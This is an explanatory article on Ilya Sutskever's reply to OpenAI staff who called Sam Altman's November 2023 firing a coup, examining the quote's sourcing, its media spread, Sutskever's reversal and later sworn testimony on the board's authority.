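# Sutskever's "You can call it this way" reply when OpenAI staff called Altman's firing a coup

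## The firing and what Sutskever told staff

On 17 November 2023, the board of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, sat on the board. At an all-hands meeting that afternoon, a few hours after the firing, employees asked him whether it was a coup. "You can call it this way," he began, adding that he understood why they would but disagreed with the word. In his view, the board had done its duty to the mission of the nonprofit that controlled the company. The technology news site The Information reported the exchange that evening in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* (2023), by Jon Victor, Stephanie Palazzolo, Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati, which cited a transcript of the meeting.

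"You can call it this way" sounds like an admission when quoted alone. Whether it was one depends on the rest of Sutskever's answer, what sort of company OpenAI was, and what its staff had been through that day.

### The board and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary with "capped" profits, which limited investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole. The directors' job was to create safe AGI "that is broadly beneficial", according to *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023). They did not owe investors the highest return. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the range of intellectual work that people do. In August 2018, Altman sent Elon Musk, another co-founder, a term sheet for investors under which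 the directors' fiduciary duties, their obligations to act in another party's interest, ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit".

By late 2023 the subsidiary was a very large business. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had gained users faster than any earlier technology. Microsoft had announced a $10 billion investment in January 2023, and by October the company was valued at about $80 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board, so its investment gave it no vote there.

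Six directors had a vote, three others having left the board earlier in the year. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, worked for the company. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman. OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting.

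Sutskever was in an unusual position among the four because he worked under Altman at the company but also sat on the board to which Altman answered. Two days after the firing, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss". *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) includes the message among documents from Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Scott was giving Microsoft's best understanding from outside the boardroom, so his message is weak evidence of Sutskever's motive. But it does show that a well-placed observer saw a senior subordinate as having helped to remove his own boss. That alone might bring the word "coup" to mind, whatever the bylaws allowed.

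### Friday, 17 November 2023

The board had voted the day before, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey. Altman seems to have had no idea. That Wednesday he had recorded an interview for a podcast that Kevin Roose of the New York Times co-hosts, and talked at length about ChatGPT and his plans for OpenAI. Roose recalled no hint that anything was wrong.

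At noon Pacific time on Friday, Altman joined a video meeting at Sutskever's request, and the board told him he was fired, according to Brockman, who chaired the board but was not in the meeting. Within about half an hour, Sutskever told Brockman about the firing on a separate call and said that Brockman would lose the chair, though the board wanted him to stay on staff. OpenAI then announced the firing and gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

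The time stamps on The Information's news briefings give a fairly clear timeline of the rest of the day. The first briefing on the firing went up at 1:00 p.m. The next, at 1:42 p.m., reported that OpenAI was preparing an all-hands for employees shocked by the news. The meeting took place that afternoon, but none of the reports give the hour. At 7:13 p.m. the site ran a briefing on a split among OpenAI's leaders over AI "safety", and the longer report with Sutskever's answer came out the same evening. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours of the firing, and at 9:30 p.m. The Information covered a timeline of the day that Brockman had posted on X.

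The staff who questioned Sutskever had known of the firing for a few hours at most. They had learned of it at almost the same moment as the public and had been guessing at the reason. A summary of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) lists some of the guesses, including that Altman was about to run for political office, had a personal scandal, or had conflicts of interest. The official phrase about candour ruled out very little. Employees learned only early the next morning, from an internal memo, that the cause was a "breakdown in communication" and not "malfeasance". At the all-hands, an employee could still reasonably wonder whether Altman had committed some serious wrong or whether four people had simply decided to get rid of him.

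### The question and the answer

According to The Information, at least two employees put the charge to Sutskever, using the terms "coup" and "hostile takeover", which have different meanings.

The firing was not a hostile takeover, which means gaining control of a company against the wishes of those who run it, usually by buying its shares. The four directors bought no shares, and their board already controlled OpenAI. "Coup" is harder to dismiss because the word has two senses. Strictly, a coup is a seizure of power outside the rules, as when army officers arrest a president. Loosely, it is any sudden and secret removal of a leader, including one that the rules permit. Someone can consistently grant that the firing was a coup in the loose sense and deny that it was one in the strict sense, and Sutskever appears to have done roughly that.

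He began with "You can call it this way." This could be an admission, like "you could say that," from someone who accepts a description but would prefer not to say it himself. It could also mean that staff were free to call it a coup, though he did not accept the word. With nothing else to go on, the first reading is probably more natural, since people who reject a description do not usually start by granting it. But the phrase is not quite idiomatic English (most native speakers would say "call it that"), and he was speaking off the cuff to an upset audience, so its tone is weak evidence of a confession.

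After saying "You can call it this way," Sutskever continued, "And I can understand why you chose this word, but I disagree with this." The two sentences are consistent if the first only gave the questioner permission to use the word "coup". If it was an admission, he withdrew it immediately, without prompting. He also described "coup" as the questioner's choice of word. The final "this" is slightly ambiguous, because he may have been disagreeing with the word or with the accusation behind it, but under either reading he did not agree that he had taken part in a coup.

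The opening of Sutskever's reply was more than politeness. By saying he understood why someone chose the word "coup", he granted that something about the firing invited it, and much about the firing did. The directors had prepared it in secret and carried it out in a single video call, leaving out the chairman of the board. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, remarked the next day that he had never heard of a corporate board firing a chief executive behind its own chairman's back. In his answer, Sutskever disputed only the word, not these facts.

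Sutskever then described the firing in his own terms. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said, which was to make sure "that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". He was claiming both that the board had the authority to fire Altman and that doing so served the mission. The first claim is easier to support, because OpenAI's board existed to serve the nonprofit's mission and boards ordinarily hire and fire chief executives. Supporting the second requires explaining what Altman had done, or was likely to do, that threatened the mission, and the reported answer contains no such explanation. Sutskever's description also does not obviously match the board's public reason. The announcement restated the mission, but it attributed the firing to Altman's lack of candour with the board. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a board that cannot trust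 what its chief executive tells it is badly placed to guard a mission, but Sutskever is not reported to have made that connection for the staff.

The Information reported that, to some employees, the question itself suggested that Sutskever might have thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly, at the expense of safety. People inside the company had been arguing about safety before the firing, so the employees had some basis for this, but they were still guessing at his reasons. In the quoted answer, Sutskever does not say that Altman moved too fast.

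An employee then asked whether "these backroom removals" were a good way to govern "the most important company in the world". Sutskever replied, "I mean, fair," and agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it. 100%."

This second answer helps explain the first. Sutskever agreed with the second criticism with some force, so he could evidently have accepted the word "coup" just as openly, but he said that he disagreed with it. Across the two replies, he conceded that the board went about the firing badly, or at least less well than it might have, but denied that the firing was illegitimate. How much he conceded is not clear. "A not ideal element" could refer to the secrecy, the speed, the lack of an explanation for staff, or all of these.

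### How well attested the remark is

The exact wording rests on a document that the public has not seen. The four reporters cited "a transcript of the meeting", which is better than one attendee's memory, but it could be an official record, machine-made captions, or whatever someone managed to type while listening. It is not publicly known which. This matters a little because the reply's meaning depends so much on small words like "this" and "but". The free portion of The Information's article stops before the answer, so many people know the wording only from excerpts that other readers copied out. Those copies agree word for word.

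Roose gave a second account of the meeting in a New York Times report that Gruber quoted at length. Roose wrote that Sutskever had defended the ouster at the all-hands, dismissed suggestions that it amounted to a "hostile takeover", and called it necessary to protect OpenAI's mission of making AI beneficial to humanity. Roose's source was a person briefed on the remarks, which probably means someone who had heard about them secondhand. That person may even have relied on the same transcript, so the report may not be fully independent confirmation. Still, a different newsroom using a different kind of source also reported that Sutskever rejected the charge and appealed to the mission.

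The accounts differ in that Roose reports a plain dismissal, without "You can call it this way" before it. Perhaps the person who briefed him left out the softer opening, or perhaps Sutskever answered the "hostile takeover" question separately and more bluntly. Either explanation would fit the transcript. Neither report supports a version in which he accepted the charge and said nothing more.

The book-length histories describe the mood of the meeting more than its words. Hao based *Empire of AI* on interviews with some 90 current and former employees, according to Fortune (2025). In the summary of the book, Sutskever, Murati and other leaders faced the staff and repeated the phrase about candour but would not explain it, and employees lost much of their remaining confidence in the board as a result. The summary has no exchange about a coup. Hagey's *The Optimist*, also from 2025, is a biography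 of Altman. The summary of her excerpt in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* likewise describes directors who were reluctant to give their reasons, and it doesn't mention the remark. Both accounts are consistent with the reported answer, because a director who had decided not to give reasons would be likely to appeal to duty and mission without particulars.

No recording or full transcript of the all-hands seems to have become public. Sutskever is not known to have denied or corrected the quotation, which has circulated since the evening of the firing. The exhibits from Musk v. Altman do not appear to include a transcript of the meeting, but there are so many that one could have been missed. In the published excerpts of the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his testimony in that case on 1 October 2025, no lawyer asks him about the all-hands or the word "coup".

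During Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI read him a line from a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey saying that he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer" at Altman's removal. Sutskever testified that he had not expected cheering, "but I have not expected them to feel strongly either way". If that is right, he went into the all-hands meeting without expecting staff to be angry, and he probably had no prepared answer to the charge that he and three others had staged a coup.

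## How the remark spread and how the word "coup" stuck

Most people who read Sutskever's answer that weekend probably read it in a copy rather than in The Information's subscriber article. The copies all seem to come from that one article, so having many of them doesn't make it more certain that he said the words. But they show what people took him to mean, because each writer chose which words to keep and what headline to use.

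### Copies, cuts and headlines

One early copy of the remark is on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who fear dangerous AI. A user, Larks, had posted the board's announcement there under the title *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Larks, 2023). At 06:06 on 18 November another user, Burnydelic, replied with the opening of The Information's article and both of Sutskever's answers, about the coup and about "backroom removals". If the forum's clock runs on Universal Time, that was 10:06 p.m. on Friday in San Francisco, less than three hours after The Information's first briefing on the safety split.

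In Burnydelic's copy of the answer, the company's name appears as "OpenAl", with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. Text-recognition software often makes that mistake, so the words probably came from a screenshot. Burnydelic also linked to an X post by AISafetyMemes, which may have included the screenshot.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, also printed both answers in full, under the headline "OpenAI's leadership coup could slam brakes on growth in favor of AI safety". The article referred to a "Sutskever-led takeover" and introduced his words as a sign that he and other safety-minded directors "had hit the panic button" to slow things down, although the quotation doesn't mention slowing down. The newsletter AIPressRoom reposted the whole article as *OpenAI's leadership coup could slam brakes on growth*.

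On Saturday, *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* carried the answer on Slashdot, a long-running technology discussion site. The editor wrote that OpenAI had held the all-hands "addressing the charges of a 'coup'", which suggests that the company called the meeting for that purpose, but it was employees who raised the word. The post quotes the coup answer correctly, but in Sutskever's reply about backroom removals it has "not an ideal element" instead of "a not ideal element". Taken literally, that would mean that nothing about the firing was ideal.

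Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, included both of Sutskever's answers in a compilation titled "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend". He kept Sutskever's disagreement with the word "coup", but presented the first answer as a response to "many calling this a 'board coup'", which makes a question from at least two employees read as a charge from people in general.

Other writers shortened the answer. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup could signal a shift in focus*, published by The Decoder, reported that Sutskever told staff the firing was not a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". It left out both "You can call it this way" and his remark that he could understand the choice of word. Michael Tsai (mjtsai, 2023) shortened the answer further in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*. He copied The Information's sentence about the employees' question and added his own summary of the reply in square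 brackets, "He said it did not".

In the passage of his Ars Technica article that Tsai later copied, Benj Edwards quoted only Sutskever's sentence about the board doing its duty. The article's headline called the firing a "surprise board coup". Willison (2023), in *Details emerge of surprise board coup that ousted CEO Sam Altman*, a blog entry named after that headline, recommended the article on 18 November as the best condensed summary he had seen. Someone who read only the headline and that passage would have learned that there had been a coup and that Sutskever considered it the board's duty, but not that he had disagreed with the word.

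| Copy | "You can call it this way" | The disagreement | The duty sentence | "Coup" in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnydelic's comment, in Larks | Kept | Kept | Kept | No |
| VentureBeat | Kept | Kept | Kept | Yes |
| Slashdot | Kept | Kept | Kept | No |
| Mowshowitz | Kept | Kept | Kept | No |
| The Decoder | Dropped | Hardened into a flat denial | Kept | No |
| Tsai, first version | Dropped | Hardened into a flat denial | Dropped | No |
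| Ars Technica, passage copied by Tsai | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Yes |

Every copy in the table that has "You can call it this way" also has "I disagree with this". Writers who shortened the answer cut the opening "You can call it this way", which made Sutskever sound firmer than he had been. Kevin Roose's separate account in the New York Times, with its plain dismissal of "hostile takeover", also made him sound firmer. Somebody may have shared the opening by itself on X, but no dated example has come to light.

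Where Sutskever's answer looked like a confession that weekend, it was mostly because of the words around it. VentureBeat used "leadership coup" in its headline and "takeover" in its text before quoting the reply, which starts "You can call it this way". After those words, the phrase sounds like an admission, and the disagreement that follows sounds like a quibble. The Decoder worked from the same few sentences but presented Sutskever as rejecting an accusation.

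Slashdot readers split in much the same way in the comments below the full answer. One wrote, under the heading "Not a coup", that hiring and firing is what a board of directors is for. Another concluded that Sutskever had "engineered a palace coup". Neither cited what he had said at the all-hands, and they may have already held these opinions before reading it.

The word "coup" was already in use outside the company. On the Friday of the firing, the investor Ron Conway wrote that it looked like "a Board coup" of a kind not seen since Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. The technology reporter Kara Swisher called it a "badly managed coup de Sam", and reported that one person on Altman's side had called it a "coup" while another source thought the firing was the right move. By Saturday evening the phrase was in a Fortune headline, in quotation marks. The article, *Here are the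 latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), does not mention Sutskever's answer. "Coup" would very probably have caught on even if he had never been asked about it.

### Did "duty to the mission" mean slowing AI down?

Sutskever did not say that the board had fired Altman to slow AI down for safety's sake, though many people also concluded this from his remark. A board could serve a mission of building AGI "that benefits all of humanity" by slowing the work, speeding it up, or removing a chief executive it could not supervise. On Friday, a commenter in the thread that Larks started made nearly the same point about the board's announcement, which used similar language. He thought it could signal more caution or, if the directors saw the mission differently, more speed and openness.

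There were still decent reasons to think safety was involved. The Information headlined its article with a disagreement over AI "safety" and reported in the first sentence that the firing followed internal arguments about whether OpenAI was developing the technology safely enough. It added in the summary line of that evening's briefing that the divisions "could explain" Altman's abrupt departure. Sutskever helped lead the team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Users of the forum also pointed out that two of the other three directors who fired Altman, Toner and McCauley, had ties to effective altruism.

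Other reporters' sources gave similar accounts. Swisher's sources said the company's "profit direction" and speed under Altman were at odds with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times, a person familiar with the matter described disputes between Altman and his board, particularly Sutskever, over safety, the speed of development and commercialisation. The Deccan Herald carried an account in which three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he increasingly feared the technology could be dangerous and thought Altman was paying too little attention to the risk.

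These reports make it quite likely that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about safety. They are much weaker evidence that this disagreement was why four directors voted to fire Altman. The sources were anonymous, the reports may have shared some of them, and a firing that "followed" an argument wasn't necessarily caused by it. Some sources also gave other reasons. Two people in the Deccan Herald's account said that Sutskever also objected to his diminished role in the company. Insiders quoted in Ars Technica coverage, which Slashdot excerpted, described the firing as mostly a power play that grew out of a clash over Altman's management style and appetite for publicity.

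Some of the apparent support came from careless paraphrase. The Decoder wrote that Sutskever "implicitly confirmed" the rumours about safety, citing The Information. But The Information had reported only a guess that some employees drew from their colleagues' question, not an admission in his answer. The Decoder also paraphrased him as saying that the board's duty was to ensure the development of "a safe AGI", but the sentence it then quoted doesn't include the word "safe".

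The first statement against the idea that the board fired Altman over safety came within a day. On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted because of "malfeasance" or anything related to the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Oreskovic quotes the memo from the news site Axios. News reports tended to pick out "malfeasance", but "safety" is the word that matters here. The denial doesn't rule out a safety motive, because Lightcap was writing about OpenAI's practices, and a director might find no fault with those and still believe that Altman was steering the company somewhere dangerous. Lightcap was also not on the board, and by his own account the company had been talking to the directors to "better understand" their reasons.

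The directors gave a fuller explanation on Sunday night. In a memo to staff, which the New York Times saw and a user in the Larks thread copied out, they called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". All four directors signed, including Sutskever. The memo connected Altman's candour to the mission, which Sutskever's reported answer at the all-hands had not done. On this account, the board could have had a "duty to the mission" to fire Altman without any dispute over the pace of AI. The memo is better evidence of what Sutskever meant than anything employees or the press inferred, although each signer may have had other motives too.

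Emmett Shear, whom the board named interim chief executive that same night, directly addressed the idea that Altman was fired over safety. He wrote that he had checked the reasoning before taking the job and that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Its reasoning was "completely different from that". The word "specific" allows for a general unease about Altman and risk, but "completely different" makes that unlikely. Shear had a motive to play safety down, since he needed to calm staff and investors, and in the same passage he said that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. But he had publicly argued for slowing AI development considerably, so he was unlikely to find a safety motive embarrassing in principle. He was also reporting what he had learned from the people who made the decision, so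 he was closer to it than most of the anonymous sources.

On 20 November, at least one forum user wrote that the new information "demolishes my previous theory". Much of the press did not change its account. Six months later, *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* (Moon, 2024) still described the episode as an attempt to remove Altman "over safety concerns" and did not mention Lightcap or Shear. The Decoder, by contrast, later published an article that attributed the firing to a boardroom power struggle and a loss of trust. It brought up safety only to explain why honesty mattered so much, since the directors wanted a chief executive whom a safety-conscious company could believe. After Sutskever testified about his reasons in 2025, Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, wrote that the fight had been mostly about "ordinary business issues".

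### "Coup" as the ordinary name

Sutskever's objection to the word seems to have persuaded few people inside OpenAI. In a report by Kali Hays that Tsai added to his post on 22 November, a person familiar with the matter described the going theory among staff as a straightforward "coup" by the board, and said that any reason the directors now gave held little or no sway.

By the following spring, journalists had stopped putting quotation marks around "coup". Fortune (2024), reporting in May on Sutskever's departure, mentioned "the spectacular nature of the coup" in passing. Moon wrote of "the failed coup against Altman" and quoted The Atlantic on "Sutskever's aborted coup". Two weeks later, when Toner gave her first long interview about the firing, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) introduced her as one of the "ringleaders" of an unsuccessful coup.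 That September, when Murati left, Fortune (2024) named Sutskever as the executive "most deeply enmeshed in the coup" and counted Murati among those associated with it.

The word "coup" probably stuck partly because the firing failed. When a board removes a chief executive and the decision holds, people usually end up calling it a change of leadership. Altman's firing was reversed within days, and "failed coup" is a short, vivid name for that. But the phrase blurs the two senses of the word. A journalist who writes "coup" may mean only that the firing was sudden and secret, which Sutskever never disputed, while a reader may well conclude that the directors broke the rules.

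None of this shows that Sutskever accepted the word. The 2024 passages are not based on what he told staff, and journalists can adopt a label from one another without checking whether the people involved agree with it. The risk of confusion is greatest when a writer applies the label to Sutskever's own account, as Gizmodo did in its article on his 2025 deposition, *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup*. A reader could easily take that headline to mean that he testified to attempting a coup. In the published excerpts, he explains why he wanted Altman gone, and the word "coup" is Gizmodo's.

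## Sutskever's reversal on 20 November 2023

On the Friday of the firing, Sutskever told staff that the board had done its duty to the nonprofit mission. Early on Monday he signed a letter demanding that every director resign, himself included, and wrote on X that he regretted taking part. He seems to have changed sides overnight, because his signature was still on the directors' Sunday night memo defending the firing.

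### From the all-hands to Monday morning

Someone also used the word "coup" at another Friday meeting besides the all-hands. That afternoon, the directors joined a call with about 15 OpenAI executives, who had crowded into a conference room at the office. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* gives the fullest account. It is a reprint of a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people. The directors accused Altman of lying to them, but said legal concerns kept them from giving details. Someone in the room shouted, "This is a coup." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." The executives then demanded that the board resign that night, or they would all leave.

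It isn't clear whether this call came before or after the all-hands, so Kwon may not have known that Sutskever was defending the firing as a duty. Either way, they disagreed on the first day about what the board's duty was.

Sutskever eventually gave staff two explanations that he said came from the board, according to the report by Kali Hays that described the "coup" theory inside the company. One was that Altman had given two people at OpenAI the same project. The other was that Altman had given two directors different opinions about a member of staff. Hays's source said the explanations made no sense to employees, who took them badly. Their reaction is not surprising, because managers often assign overlapping work and neither complaint sounds like grounds for firing the head of an $80 billion company without warning.

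The two explanations given to staff may have described more serious complaints without the details that made them matter to the directors. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. People with knowledge of other conversations told the New York Times that Altman had said McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley called "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered those conversations very differently. It is only a guess that the two explanations referred to these incidents.

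Over the weekend, Altman's supporters gathered at his house in San Francisco to lobby for his return. Murati joined them and told the board that she could no longer be interim chief executive. Sutskever may have missed some of this. He testified at the Musk v. Altman trial on 11 May 2026 that he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's proposal to take in Altman and other staff, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* adds that he did not initially know of the employee revolt either. He can only have been unaware of its scale, because he had faced hostile questions at the all-hands and remembered a meeting where executives told the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman.

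Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, also discussed a merger that weekend in which it would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said in his deposition that he was "very unhappy" about this, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once, and he did not say that they changed his mind about the firing, but they may have made him less willing to keep siding with the other directors.

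On Sunday night Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, called a staff meeting at the office. Only about a dozen people came, including Sutskever. In the lobby Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife, approached him in tears, pulled at his arm and begged him to reconsider. Sutskever, who had officiated at the couple's wedding in 2019, was "stone-faced", according to The New York Times.

Just before midnight, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory and invited their colleagues to follow. At 6:49 a.m. on Monday, The Information reported that Sutskever had signed the employees' letter. He had therefore changed at least his public position overnight.

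### The post and the letter

On the morning of 20 November, Sutskever wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions ..." He said he loved what they had built together and would do everything he could "to reunite the company". *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) contains the full text.

In the post, Sutskever says he regrets taking part in "the board's actions", and by denying that he meant harm he more or less accepts that harm followed. He does not say that the complaints against Altman were false or that the board had no right to act, and he does not use the word "coup". "The board's actions" certainly covers the firing, but it could also include Brockman's demotion, the refusal to explain and the choice of Shear. Sutskever could deeply regret the firing because of what it led to and still think the reasons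 for it were sound. The post does not contradict what he had told staff on Friday about the word "coup", although a reader who already thought of the firing as a coup would naturally take the post as a confession.

The letter is harder to reconcile with his earlier position. Its signers told the directors that their conduct had shown they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as the text is usually quoted, and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. They also said the directors had given no evidence for their allegations. Sutskever had himself written a 52-page memo of evidence for the three outside directors, so he knew that evidence existed, even if staff had not seen it. He probably signed to support the letter's demands for new directors and the return of Altman and Brockman, without agreeing with every line.

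Accounts of the letter give different numbers of signatures because the count rose quickly. Hetzner and Ivanova, in an article published at 7:45 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, reported more than 500 signatures and put the staff at 700. The count was about 650 later that day and finally reached 745 of about 770 employees, or nearly 97%. The New York Times gave a figure of more than 700 for Monday morning, probably because it combined counts from different times that day. Sutskever was therefore among the earlier signers.

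With Altman and Brockman gone, four directors remained, and the three outsiders could still outvote Sutskever, so his signature did not give Altman's supporters control of the board. The outsiders did not give way immediately. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit.

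### Could destroying OpenAI serve its mission?

The letter's signers also accused the directors of telling OpenAI's leaders that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission", in the text printed in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The remark was Toner's. The New York Times reported that she made it on Friday's call, in reply to Kwon, and that she said the destruction of the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". The letter's "would" sounds more like a verdict on the crisis at hand than a statement of possibility. Sutskever's memory is closer to the letter. He testified in his deposition that Toner had said something to the effect that it was consistent, and "even more directly than that".

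Toner's point is defensible as a statement about the nonprofit, since a company could be so dangerous that closing it would serve the mission. She later told the Wall Street Journal that she had been answering a lawyer's warning that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart. But her remark must have sounded to a room of people who had spent years building OpenAI as if a director did not mind losing it.

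A lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever whether he had thought that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He said that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be, but that during the crisis his answer was "definitely 'No'". So he accepted Toner's principle but did not think it applied to the crisis. His account calls for some caution, because he had just testified that he did not remember his reaction to her remark at the time.

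His words at the all-hands fit this testimony. He had described the mission as making sure "that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", which would be impossible if OpenAI ceased to exist. The formal mission, to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, doesn't specify who builds it. An unscripted sentence is limited evidence, but it suggests that Sutskever and Toner had somewhat different missions in mind from the start, and that the difference did not matter until the company was in danger.

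Sutskever could believe on Friday that the mission required removing Altman and on Monday that it required bringing him back, without changing his view of Altman or of the mission. His estimate of the damage the firing would do had changed. He had not expected strong feelings among employees, but by Monday hundreds of them were threatening to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. If they left, much the same people would probably go on building much the same technology at a company the nonprofit did not control. Even someone who agreed with Toner in principle could think this a poor way to serve the mission.

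Sutskever gave essentially this explanation at trial, saying that "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", as quoted by CTech. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he called his change of side a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate pass at the end of a game, but ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* applies the phrase to his part in removing Altman. Observer is more likely to be right, because it places the phrase next to his "had I not done this" remark, which makes sense only if he was talking about the reversal.

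Sutskever was testifying two and a half years later, and people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were. Still, he had already written in 2023 that he never meant to harm OpenAI and wanted to reunite it, so he did not invent this concern for the court. Murati made a similar judgement in June 2026. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, cites Bloomberg in reporting her remark that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. However, she had campaigned for his return, so she is not a neutral judge of whether it was necessary.

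Nobody knows whether the employees would have left, since signing a letter is easier than changing jobs. The three outside directors could argue for holding out on the grounds that a board that backs down whenever staff threaten to quit cannot really supervise a chief executive the staff like. Sutskever would have had to weigh losing that oversight against losing the company, but he does not describe doing so in his published testimony.

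### Pressure, money and second thoughts about Altman

Pressure from colleagues almost certainly played some part in Sutskever's reversal. He had worked with them for years, and Brockman was a close friend. Accounts often explain the reversal by the scene in the lobby, and the timing fits, since he changed sides within hours. But he reportedly gave no sign of yielding to Anna Brockman, and Nadella's announcement and the first wave of signatures came the same night. Personal pressure is also hard to separate from his stated reason, because friends who begged him to save the company were giving him evidence that it was in danger.

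Money is a more awkward explanation, because Sutskever had a large stake in OpenAI and stood to lose a fortune if it collapsed. At trial he valued the stake at about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. OpenAI was worth roughly a tenth as much in 2023. Scaling down the later figure in proportion gives something like $650 million, though his share of the company may have changed since then.

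In the deposition, a lawyer for Musk asked him whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been concerned about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," he answered. His own lawyer then instructed him not to say what he had thought the equity was worth. The denial carries some weight because it was under oath, but few people would admit to such a motive and no one else can check it. His history gives it some support. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. He also put his stake at risk by firing Altman, though this is weaker evidence because he had not foreseen the revolt. Saving the company and saving his shares required the same act, so his conduct on Monday doesn't show which motive he had.

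There is much less evidence that he had changed his mind about Altman. In the post he did not take back his criticisms, and at trial he still defended the reasons for the firing. WIRED reported that he blamed how the board carried it out, saying that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". He had conceded something similar at the all-hands.

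Late on 21 November, Altman and the board reached a deal for him to return as chief executive but not as a director. D'Angelo remained on the new board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

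## What reviews and sworn testimony say about the coup charge

Altman agreed to an outside review of the firing as part of the deal for his return, and most of the people involved later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. The review and the testimony let readers check Sutskever's two claims to staff, that "coup" was the wrong word and that the board had done its duty to the mission.

### The power to fire

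A coup in the strict sense breaks an organization's rules. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, includes its full bylaws of January 2016. Under those bylaws, the directors were also the corporation's "members", and a majority of them, acting as members, could remove a director by written consent without notice. The board could remove an officer, such as the chief executive, with or without cause, but only at a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice to every director or by a written consent that every director signed.

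The bylaws gave four of the six directors a way to fire Altman even though he and Brockman had no notice of a meeting and were unlikely to sign a written consent. Acting as members, the four could first remove both men from the board. They would then be the whole board and could fire the chief executive by unanimous written consent. Both men did lose their board seats in the firing, but the steps the directors took, and their order, are not publicly known. If they fired Altman as chief executive first, he may have had a procedural complaint.

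The 2016 text may also have been out of date when the board fired Altman. It caps the board at seven directors, but OpenAI had nine at the start of 2023, so it had probably changed by then. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. He found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive until October 2025, when OpenAI raised the requirement to two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

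Even Altman has acknowledged that the board had the legal power to fire him. At the trial, Musk's lawyer played a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

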